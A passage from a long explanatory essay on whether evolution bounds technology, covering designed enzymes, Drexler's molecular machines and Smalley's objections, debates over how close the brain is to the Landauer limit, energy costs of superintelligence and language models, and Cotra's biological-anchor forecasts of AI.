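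Anna Lauko, David Baker and colleagues designed enzymes that split esters, a common type of chemical bond. These enzymes use the same catalytic mechanism as many digestive enzymes but have a different overall shape. Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that chemists use as a test because no known organism needs it. Their best enzyme differed from any natural protein by more than 140 mutations and carried out 30 reactions a second. In December 2025 Donghyo Kim and colleagues described enzymes that use a zinc atom to split a bond. They found these enzymes by testing only 96 designs in each of two rounds.

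| Enzyme | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion limit | 10⁸–10⁹ |
| Carbonic anhydrase, among the fastest natural enzymes | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Designed ester-splitting enzyme (2025) | 2.2 × 10⁵ |
| Tobacco rubisco in air, improved (2026) | 1.7 × 10⁵ |
| Tobacco rubisco in air, natural | 1.2 × 10⁵ |
| Designed Kemp elimination enzyme (2025) | more than 10⁵ |
| Average natural enzyme | 10⁵ |
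| Designed zinc enzyme (2025) | 5.3 × 10⁴ |

By this measure, the designers have matched the average natural enzyme. Rubisco also looks average, because its strong affinity for carbon dioxide makes up for its low speed.

But the designers chose easy reactions. The Kemp elimination happens by itself in water, where about one molecule in a million reacts each second, so an enzyme that converts 30 molecules a second speeds it up roughly 25 million times. OMP decarboxylase, a natural enzyme that helps make the building blocks of DNA, has a similar rate of 39 a second, but without it half of the starting molecules would take 78 million years to react. It speeds up its reaction about 10¹⁷ times, far more than any designed enzyme does.

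Designers have therefore matched natural selection where the chemistry is easy, in a few years and with a few hundred attempts, but they have not shown that they can surpass the best that evolution has produced.

### Machines made of diamond

All these enzymes, natural and designed, are proteins that work in water. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a much larger departure from biology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and, with detailed calculations, in *Nanosystems* (1992). His molecular machines would have gears, bearings and arms made of stiff solids such as diamond, in which strong bonds run in every direction. The arms would press reactive molecules together at chosen spots to build objects, including more machines, with nearly every atom in its intended place.

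Stiffness matters because heat makes every part shake. A part held in place by a spring of stiffness K strays from its position by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT / K)

where kT is the thermal energy scale, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. For a stiff arm with K = 10 newtons per metre, the error is 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. For an arm a hundred times softer, the error is 0.2 nanometres, and the arm would often hit the wrong atom.

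Drexler also offered an explanation for why no organism works this way. In a 1989 essay, he argued that cells can evolve because their parts are loosely connected. A new enzyme can reach its target by drifting through the cell, so the rest of the cell doesn't have to change. In a machine where each part has to fit its neighbours exactly, nearly every small change breaks something. Cells also assemble themselves in water, which would react with many of the chemical tools Drexler has in mind. Selection therefore had neither a path to diamond machinery nor the materials for it, so its absence from nature is almost no evidence about whether it could work.

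The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had other reasons, from chemistry, for thinking that machines could not build things atom by atom. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that controlling a reaction requires controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, and that the arms needed to do this would not all fit because they are made of atoms too (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the arms would bond to the atoms they carried and fail to let go (the "sticky fingers" problem).

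Drexler replied that the proposal needs no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions precisely by holding whole molecules in position. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that it would need water and so could never make steel, silicon or anything else that cells do not make. This was partly wrong, since Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. Smalley's stronger objection was the broader one that Drexler had not specified a set of reactions that would build a whole machine.

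Yudkowsky, who takes Drexler's side, wrote in 2021 that "biology is simply not that efficient", especially at complicated things that it started doing recently (quoted in Cannell 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*). ATP synthase may be close to perfect, but it is extremely old and everything else in the cell depends on it. Elsewhere Yudkowsky compares flesh with diamond and points out that weak forces hold a protein in its folded shape. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 350 kilojoules per mole, while a typical protein's folded shape is only 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole more stable than a loose chain.

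But weak forces are also useful. The protein chain has strong bonds along its whole length, and the weak ones let it move. Rubisco, for example, closes a flexible loop over its sugar and reopens it in every cycle. Cells also need to take their proteins apart and reuse them, which would be hard with diamond.

Cannell, an AI engineer, replies that cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least energy that thermodynamics allows. Cannell holds that energy efficiency is the main constraint on any tiny machine that copies itself, and that no future technology will do significantly better than cells.

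There is good evidence for part of this. A ribosome uses the energy of about four ATP molecules, or some 80 kT, to add one amino acid to a protein. Picking the right one out of 20 requires at least kT × ln 20, or about 3 kT, by the same physics that gives the Landauer limit. Christopher Kempes and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2017 and put protein-making at about an order of magnitude above the minimum, which is "near the limit" if a factor of ten or so counts as near. Much of the excess energy makes the ribosome faster and more accurate.

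The claim does not extend to everything cells do. A leaf captures at most a few percent of the sunlight that hits it, and solar cells capture far more. Energy efficiency is only one measure of a machine. A reader of Cannell's essay suggested others, such as physical tasks per second, on which bodies are far from any limit. A diamond machine that used as much energy per step as a ribosome could still be stronger, work at higher temperatures, or make materials that no cell can make. LeConte overlooked the same distinction when he argued from birds.

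Cannell's evidence therefore rules out large energy savings on tasks like protein-making. It does not rule out Drexler's machines, but it also does not show that anyone can build them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

The experiments so far are modest. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone, at about −195°C. This answers the strongest version of the sticky-fingers objection, but only for one element on one surface. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a small synthetic molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. It takes about 12 hours to make each bond,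 while a bacterial ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second.

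## The energy efficiency of the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the power the body uses at rest, and that energy has to come from food. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so the selection pressure to make them more energy-efficient is old and steady, as is the pressure on rubisco. The argument should therefore be stronger here than it was for wheels or radio. In this case, the argument is that no organism does the work of a human brain on a fifth of a watt, so perhaps no machine can either.

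Comparing the brain with existing computers doesn't show how efficient future machines could be. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* calls brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known, and notes that the human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But the supercomputer also does far more arithmetic, so its higher power use doesn't by itself show that it is less efficient.

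Forecasters have therefore turned to physics, which sets a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses about half a million times more energy than this minimum, while Cannell thinks the factor is closer to ten.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. It has two possible states, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so afterwards it has one possible state and its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means absorbing heat of at least

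E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature (about 310 kelvin), so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The energy per bit is so small that nobody measured it for half a century after Landauer proposed the limit. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first successful experiment, in which physicists used a laser to create two wells for a tiny bead and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

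Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) discusses designs for reversible computers, which preserve all their information and could in principle waste almost no energy, though practical versions would still waste some.

Ordinary computers need considerably more than the Landauer limit, because a bit has to survive the random jostling of heat. A switch keeps its two states apart with an energy barrier E, and the chance of finding it in the wrong state is roughly

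error rate ≈ e^(−E/kT)

If E is only kT ln 2, the error rate is one half, which makes the switch useless. At room temperature (300 kelvin), a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, gives an error rate of about 2%, and a barrier of 1 eV gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. An ordinary chip dissipates all of a bit's energy whenever it switches, so a more realistic minimum for it is 1 eV, or about 56 times the Landauer limit.

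Cannell gives the error rate at 1 eV as 10⁻²⁵. At that rate, a chip with ten billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would make an error about every 12 days. The formula instead implies about 160 errors a second. But a barrier of 1.5 eV is enough to reduce the error rate to 10⁻²⁵, so the mistake makes little difference to Cannell's energy estimates.

### Cannell's estimate for the brain

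In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell estimates the minimum energy the brain's wiring and synapses could use and compares the total with a budget of about 10 watts.

Cannell models a wire or a nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses energy to pass a bit along. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so at 1 eV per tile, sending one bit one millimetre takes about 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which Cannell rounds to 100. With only 0.1 eV per tile and a lot of error correction, it takes about 10. Real wires on chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which Cannell takes as confirmation of the model. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibres carrying about 10 bits a second, so signalling should need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

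For the synapses, Cannell assumes that each one multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, as a connection in an artificial neural network does. It does this in analog form, meaning that the size of a current represents a number. The current consists of separate charged particles, and each has some probability α of failing to do its part, so the total is noisy. With N particles, the precision is

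bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe N α(1 − α))

At the brain's working voltage of about 70 millivolts, α is at least 0.06, and the formula reduces to about ½ log₂ N. Eight bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, therefore requires about 65,000 particles. Each particle takes roughly 0.1 eV, so one multiplication takes at least 6,000 eV. If the brain's synapses perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, they need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

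This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed precision, because every extra bit requires four times as many particles. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in one part of the brain at around five bits, which would make the minimum 64 times lower. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones dominate the average energy use. The estimated number of ions that cross the membrane when a synapse fires is also roughly what an 8-bit multiplier would need, but this does not show that synapses achieve 8-bit precision.

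Cannell estimates that wiring and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, so a 10-watt brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum. Cannell describes this as within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a brain of its size.

### Size and speed

Cannell thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it strictly needs to be, and at most a hundred times, partly because a smaller brain would be harder to cool. The brain gives off 10 watts of heat through about 0.01 square metres of surface. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its temperature would settle at about 90°C. A brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach almost 900°C.

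Critics pointed out that blood cools the brain by direct contact, so the formula for radiated heat does not apply. They also pointed out that a smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less power. Cannell replied that the temperatures only indicate how much cooling a brain would need, and that this part of the argument was not central.

Speed matters more to the overall case than energy efficiency. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at about a billion cycles a second and send signals at around half the speed of light, so they are about a million times faster on both measures.

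In Cannell's view, the brain is slow because running faster would take more power. Circuits at the brain's low voltage could switch about a million times a second, but each operation uses a minimum amount of energy, so power rises in proportion to speed. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. With a fixed amount of power, a designer has to choose between a huge, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell argues that the huge, slow memory is better for a learner, which has to store what it has experienced.

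This explains why an animal would have a slow brain, but a data centre can supply the 10 kilowatts. Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence would have little advantage in speed of thought over an artificial brain if both used the same kind of conventional hardware and ran at the same clock speed. One critic noted that this condition rules out any difference in hardware speed by definition. Cannell agreed that digital minds could think much faster than people, but expects the fastest ones to resemble brains in design, because brains need so few steps to reach an answer.

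### What the estimates imply about AI

Cannell reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after AI matches the brain. At the pace of improvement in 2022, that would take perhaps two decades, but AI systems that designed their own hardware might do it much faster, in the rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that forecasters call a hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible gains will have been made by the time engineers match it, and progress should then be slower.

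Cannell expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, followed by continuous but dramatic progress towards a technological singularity around 2048. Cannell estimated that a single graphics processor (GPU) from 2021 could already do about as many operations per second as a brain, although it had less than a thousandth of the memory. Somebody who knew the brain's remaining secrets could therefore train about a thousand brain-sized agents on a thousand GPUs in about a month, for about $1 million.

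Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the brain's hardware. In a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he points out that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can carry another signal. He infers that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He therefore thinks an AI could in principle compute far more efficiently than a brain.

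### The prize debate

In April 2023, a reader of Cannell's work offered a $250 prize for a thorough check of its technical claims. The offer drew more than a hundred comments. In July, the organiser awarded four participants $150 each, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He described his assessment as a layman's and chose the winners for contributing new technical arguments, not for being right.

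DaemonicSigil, one of the winners, set out the main objections in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. The laws of physics do not require multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV at about 0.02 eV per bit. Cannell's figure of 6,000 eV is almost 19,000 times higher.

Cannell replied that this ignores what a real multiplier needs, and that seems right for conventional chips. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has about two thousand transistors. If half of them switch and each wastes 1 eV, the multiplication uses about 1,000 eV, not counting losses in the wires between them. To use only 0.32 eV, a machine would have to do all the intermediate steps without losing any information.

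DaemonicSigil also disputed the idea that reliably erasing a bit requires 1 eV. The barrier that protects a bit has to be high only while the bit must be kept. To erase the bit, the machine can lower the barrier and then slowly raise the energy of the unwanted state, so that the particle representing the bit drifts into the other state.

DaemonicSigil tested this in a later post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, by simulating a particle that hops between a few states and requiring an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Erasing the bit with the barrier up used about 20 kT. Lowering the barrier first reduced this to 0.81 kT, close to the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, but the erasure then took about 1,200 times as long as a typical hop.

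Cannell objected that moving the barrier is itself an operation, and that erasing its bits would require the full amount of energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, so its movement carries no information. Landauer's original analysis also relies on changing the energy of the states from outside.

Michael Frank, an engineer whose work on reversible computing both sides had cited, eventually joined the discussion and explained that his 1 eV figure was for conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them, which can be substantial. DaemonicSigil was therefore right that physics allows erasure with less energy, but nobody has shown that a useful machine could exploit this.

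### Wires

Cannell's model of wires came off worst in the debate. Another winner, spxtr, tested its floor of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre against a commercially available coaxial cable. Suppose someone feeds one watt into a 100-metre length of it, at frequencies up to 5 gigahertz. According to the manufacturer's figures, a little over 900 milliwatts turns into heat and the rest arrives at the far end. The most information that a channel of bandwidth B can carry is

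C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where S is the power of the received signal and N is the power of the noise. With only thermal noise in the cable, S is about 3.7 billion times N, and the capacity is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost heat by the number of bits and the length of the cable gives 0.05 to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the supposed floor.

The cable is about two centimetres thick, too thick to use inside a chip or a skull. It shows that thermodynamics does not impose Cannell's lower limit, but thin wires may still need a lot of energy for other reasons. Spxtr concluded that chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of many engineering constraints.

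Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, explained why the Landauer limit does not apply to each tile of a wire. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the voltage along the rest of it rises almost simultaneously. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different values, so the wire doesn't copy a bit from one tile to the next.

Standard electronics explains the cost of chip wires without any tiles. Charging a wire of capacitance c to a voltage V takes an energy of

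E = ½cV²

A typical chip wire has a capacitance of around 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so at 1 volt the energy is 100 femtojoules per millimetre. This matches Cannell's figure, but at a tenth of a volt the formula gives 1 femtojoule per millimetre, whereas Cannell's model gives 10. The agreement that Cannell took as confirmation therefore seems to be a coincidence of the voltage that chips use.

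Cannell continued to defend the model, arguing that a bit needs about 1 eV at every step along a wire regardless of its voltage. But Cannell called one reader's complaint about wording fair. The reader had said that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" was misleading shorthand for "near the limit of what is possible unless somebody makes reversible computing work". Cannell said the claim had always been about conventional computers, which discard information as they run.

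The organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it. By the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

Cannell had dismissed reversible computing as the field of a lone researcher, Frank, and a few graduate students. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Frank built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories as ordinary chips approached their physical limits. The physicist Hannah Earley, who published an influential analysis of reversible computers in 2022, co-founded Vaire Computing, which is trying to build them. The field is still small, but a forecast about what superintelligent engineers could never build should not depend on how many people work on it now.

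### Deciding what a synapse does

The Landauer limit is a minimum energy per bit, so how far the brain is from it depends on how many bits one thinks a synapse has to process. If the brain uses 20 watts to produce 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, each event uses between 125,000 and 1.25 million eV. The table compares that energy with the limit under three views of what an event accomplishes.

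| What one synaptic event accomplishes | Minimum energy (eV) | Energy used by the brain, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 | 7 million to 70 million |
| An ideal digital 8-bit multiplication (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 | 400,000 to 4 million |
| An analog 8-bit multiplication (Cannell) | 6,000 | 20 to 200 |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is near the bottom of the range in the second row. Cannell's factor of about ten is lower than what the third row shows because Cannell also counts the wiring and assumes a budget of 10 watts. They disagree mostly because they chose different rows.

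Other estimates vary widely. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. It assumes that the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, that each operation erases 128 bits, and that computing and communication use only 3 of the brain's 15 to 20 watts. With 10¹⁵ operations a second and the other assumptions unchanged, the factor would be about 8,000. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the gap at about six orders of magnitude, but warns that this compares different units, since one arithmetic operation involves many bits.

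Any figure for the energy efficiency of learning also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a system that reuses its memory can learn at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. But a system supplied with blank memory can in principle learn while producing almost no heat, if one does not count the energy used to blank that memory.

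Yudkowsky put the case against Cannell most directly in the prize discussion. After each signal across a synapse, the cell has to take back about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and pump thousands of ions back out. He found it hard to believe that a process with so many irreversible steps could be within three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell agreed that the process would be extremely wasteful if it only passed on a single bit. But he argued that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it as the brain learns, and that doing this precisely requires many particles.

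That may describe what synapses do, but it does not show that thinking requires it. Another participant pointed out that Cannell estimated how much computation it takes to imitate a synapse, which could be far more than the synapse contributes to the brain's reasoning. Nobody knows how large the difference is. The physicist David Wolpert expressed similar uncertainty in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He thinks the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has made it very efficient, but says that researchers are "basically clueless" about how its computation works and so cannot even state the problem precisely.

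Wolpert nevertheless expects neurons to be far from the limit, and to do much worse than ribosomes, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. He co-wrote the 2017 comparison of protein-making with the Landauer limit, and in the conversation he put ribosomes within about two orders of magnitude of it. He puts silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude from the limit. Unlike Frank, he doubts that reversible computing can help, because anyone who reuses the machine has to erase everything it has stored. The usual answer is that the machine can copy its result and then run backwards, which clears the intermediate steps without erasing them. That leaves only the input and the result to erase, so the saving should be greatest for long calculations with short answers.

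### What natural selection could have improved

There is good evidence that selection has made neurons energy-efficient within the limits of their basic design. In 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger measured the electrical pulses in a type of nerve fibre in the rat brain and found that the fibres let in only about 1.3 times as much sodium as the pulses required. The older textbook estimate, from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, was about four times the minimum. Pumping sodium back out is one of a neuron's main uses of energy, so selection appears to have removed most of this waste from rat neurons.

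But all these neurons signal by letting ions through a membrane. Animals have used this method since before they had brains, and it is probably a local optimum, because a lineage could not switch to another method without losing working nerves in the process. Cells also cannot make the alternatives, such as metal wires, transistors or superconductors. In the earlier calculation, q is high for a neuron that uses slightly less energy and very low for a computer that works by other means. The brain's energy use is therefore decent evidence of how efficient ion channels can be, but weak evidence of the limit for all physical systems. To establish that wider limit, Cannell needed the separate argument from physics, which holds only for machines that discard information as they run.

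### Whether AI needs to be efficient

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer will ever be much more energy-efficient than the brain, this would limit what an AI can do only if energy were the scarce resource.

Byrnes did not think electricity costs would prevent AI from competing with human workers. He imagined a server that matches a person's abilities but uses 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $3 an hour, while the US federal minimum wage is $7.25. The server could use about 2,400 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost more than the minimum wage. Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity to run them.

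Cannell largely agreed, but noted that energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply. Cannell added that the world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such servers. This is a real limit, but 250 million tireless workers would still outnumber the American labour force. Cannell wrote elsewhere that AI would outcompete human brains through scale, speed and power instead of energy efficiency, just as aircraft surpassed birds. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* similarly argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

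Efficiency still affects how fast AI could improve, since an AI that can't make its hardware more efficient has to acquire more of it. Cannell's argument is strongest against one scenario, in which a system improves itself a millionfold within days on the computers it already has. Even there, the argument depends on both the limit on hardware and the claim that the system could not find much better software, which Cannell admits is "softer and less quantitative".

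### Stiefel and Coggan's energy equation

The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy does rule out superintelligence with present-day technology. They estimate the power that it would need as

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

where E(brain) is 12 watts, f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match, and s is how far it has to exceed them. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. For f they use 2.7 × 10¹³. Matching all 8 billion people then takes 8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Even with G set to 1, the answer is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

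The result depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate each second of brain activity. Scaling up to a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, which is then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time.

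This calculation contains an arithmetic error. It uses 9 × 10⁸ as the result of dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10⁸, so f should be about four times smaller.

The method is a much larger problem, because it measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's biology on a computer instead of the energy needed to do what the brain does. The same method can make the brain look almost 10¹⁵ times less efficient than a chip. A person might take two minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, during which the brain uses 2,400 joules. A chip can do the same multiplication with a few trillionths of a joule.

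Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation, including much of the complex processing inside each neuron. They say that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but that this would only reduce the problem, not solve it. With G set to 1, that saving brings their estimate down to 970 gigawatts, below the US capacity of 1,200 gigawatts. Correcting f as well lowers it to about 240 gigawatts. That is still an implausibly large amount of power for one machine, but it no longer supports their claim that any reasonable assumptions put superintelligence far beyond the supply of a large industrial country.

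Sharma starts from the measured efficiency of AI chips and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Sharma assumes that chips perform 10¹² operations per joule in real use and that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. At those rates, all the energy humanity uses could run the equivalent of about two billion brains, give or take a factor of ten. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition today. By this measure, the brain is still roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware, which is far below a factor of 10¹³.

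### Energy per word

Language models allow a more direct comparison because they can now do some of the same work as people. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that each uses per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips mostly used less, based on public measurements and an average of two tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per word.

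The comparison counts all the energy the brain uses while a person speaks, including the energy for seeing and keeping the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp defends this by arguing that a person cannot switch those functions off. The comparison also treats all words as equally valuable, but a model that writes ten words of private reasoning for each word of its answer uses eleven times the stated energy per useful word.

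The models also achieve this efficiency only when they serve many users at once. A chip spends much of its energy moving the model's parameters out of memory, and it can share that cost between all the requests it handles together. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in a batch, k is the fixed cost of loading the parameters and m is the extra cost of each request. With one user, the whole of k falls on that user's words. With a hundred, each pays 1% of it. A brain is efficient with a single conversation because its memory is in its synapses, where the computation happens. It also holds far more, since its synapses store an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest chip in the survey.

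People's clearest energy advantage over AI models is in training. A human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, which Olin-Ammentorp finds is about what it takes to train a fairly small model of 10 billion parameters. Large models take thousands of megawatt-hours. But engineers can copy a trained model as often as they like, whereas every person has to grow up separately, so the training energy per working copy can still be lower for the model.

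The result for words is surprising, because the chips are no more efficient than the brain at single operations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and most of the 170 AI chips in the survey fall below even the lower figure. The models make up for this by doing fewer operations. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per word, while a brain has 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events in the time it takes to say a word, a hundred to a thousand times as many. Even if no hardware could ever beat the brain's energy per operation, a machine could still do some of the brain's work with less energy by using fewer operations.

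## Biological anchors: forecasting AI from the brain and from evolution

Forecasters also predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a brain performs, or how much it took to evolve one, and working out when engineers will be able to afford the same amount. They usually call such an estimate a biological anchor. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the rate of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

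Suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for human intelligence, given the right program. Treating this figure as a minimum too is a numerical version of the argument that evolution has not done it, so it cannot be done. The reasoning is that no organism has achieved human intelligence with less computation, so no machine can.

It is hard to dispute that the brain shows intelligence is physically possible, but this doesn't help anyone find a program that produces it. A machine would need about as much computation as the brain to match it only if natural selection had already cut the brain's computation about as far as it can go. Selection had some reason to do so, because every signal between neurons uses energy. But language models already do some of the brain's work with far fewer operations, so that work doesn't seem to require as much computation as the brain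 uses.

### How much computation a brain performs

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

AI Impacts puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and the average neuron's firing rate at 0.1 to 2 times a second. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used rounder figures that give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The computation needed to imitate each signal's effect is the hardest factor to settle. If a synapse only multiplies the signal by a stored weight, about 1 FLOP is enough. If the timing of signals and the chemistry of the synapse also matter, it may take 100. Multiplying signals per second by FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵.

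Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried three other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power used for that job to the whole brain. Another uses the Landauer limit to cap how many bits a 20-watt brain could erase each second. The third is based on how much information the brain's parts can exchange. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

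Chips with the speed of a brain are now common. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chips that Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that AI uses. The hard part is producing the program, which engineers now do by training a neural network. Training takes far more computation than running the network afterwards.

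### Cotra's six anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the best-known forecast of its kind. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it.

Cotra assumed that the trained model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second's worth of human experience, because engineered products usually perform worse than natural ones. In a brief comparison, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had found that human artefacts tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, and three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost.

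The smallest anchor is the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra guessed that engineers would need about a thousand times more computation than a lifetime, partly because machines were learning from much more experience than people get. Cotra then lowered the probability of the smallest figures, since companies could already have afforded training runs of that size and nobody had a transformative model. This raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

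The largest anchor is the computation performed over all of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by a population of 10²¹ animals, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what a nematode worm's nervous system does. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimate can treat every ancestor as a worm because worms are so numerous that, on these figures, they perform slightly more computation today than all human brains combined.

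There is very little reason to think that engineers need as much computation as evolution used. Selection may have made brains economical, but it did not favour evolving them with less computation. Cotra points out that animal populations were as large as their habitats allowed, probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals left offspring. Engineers can use smaller populations and tests that depend less on luck. They have also built machines that recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. On Cotra's figures, all of AlphaStar's training used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution.

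Three of the other anchors combine the brain's computation with trends in existing neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × D

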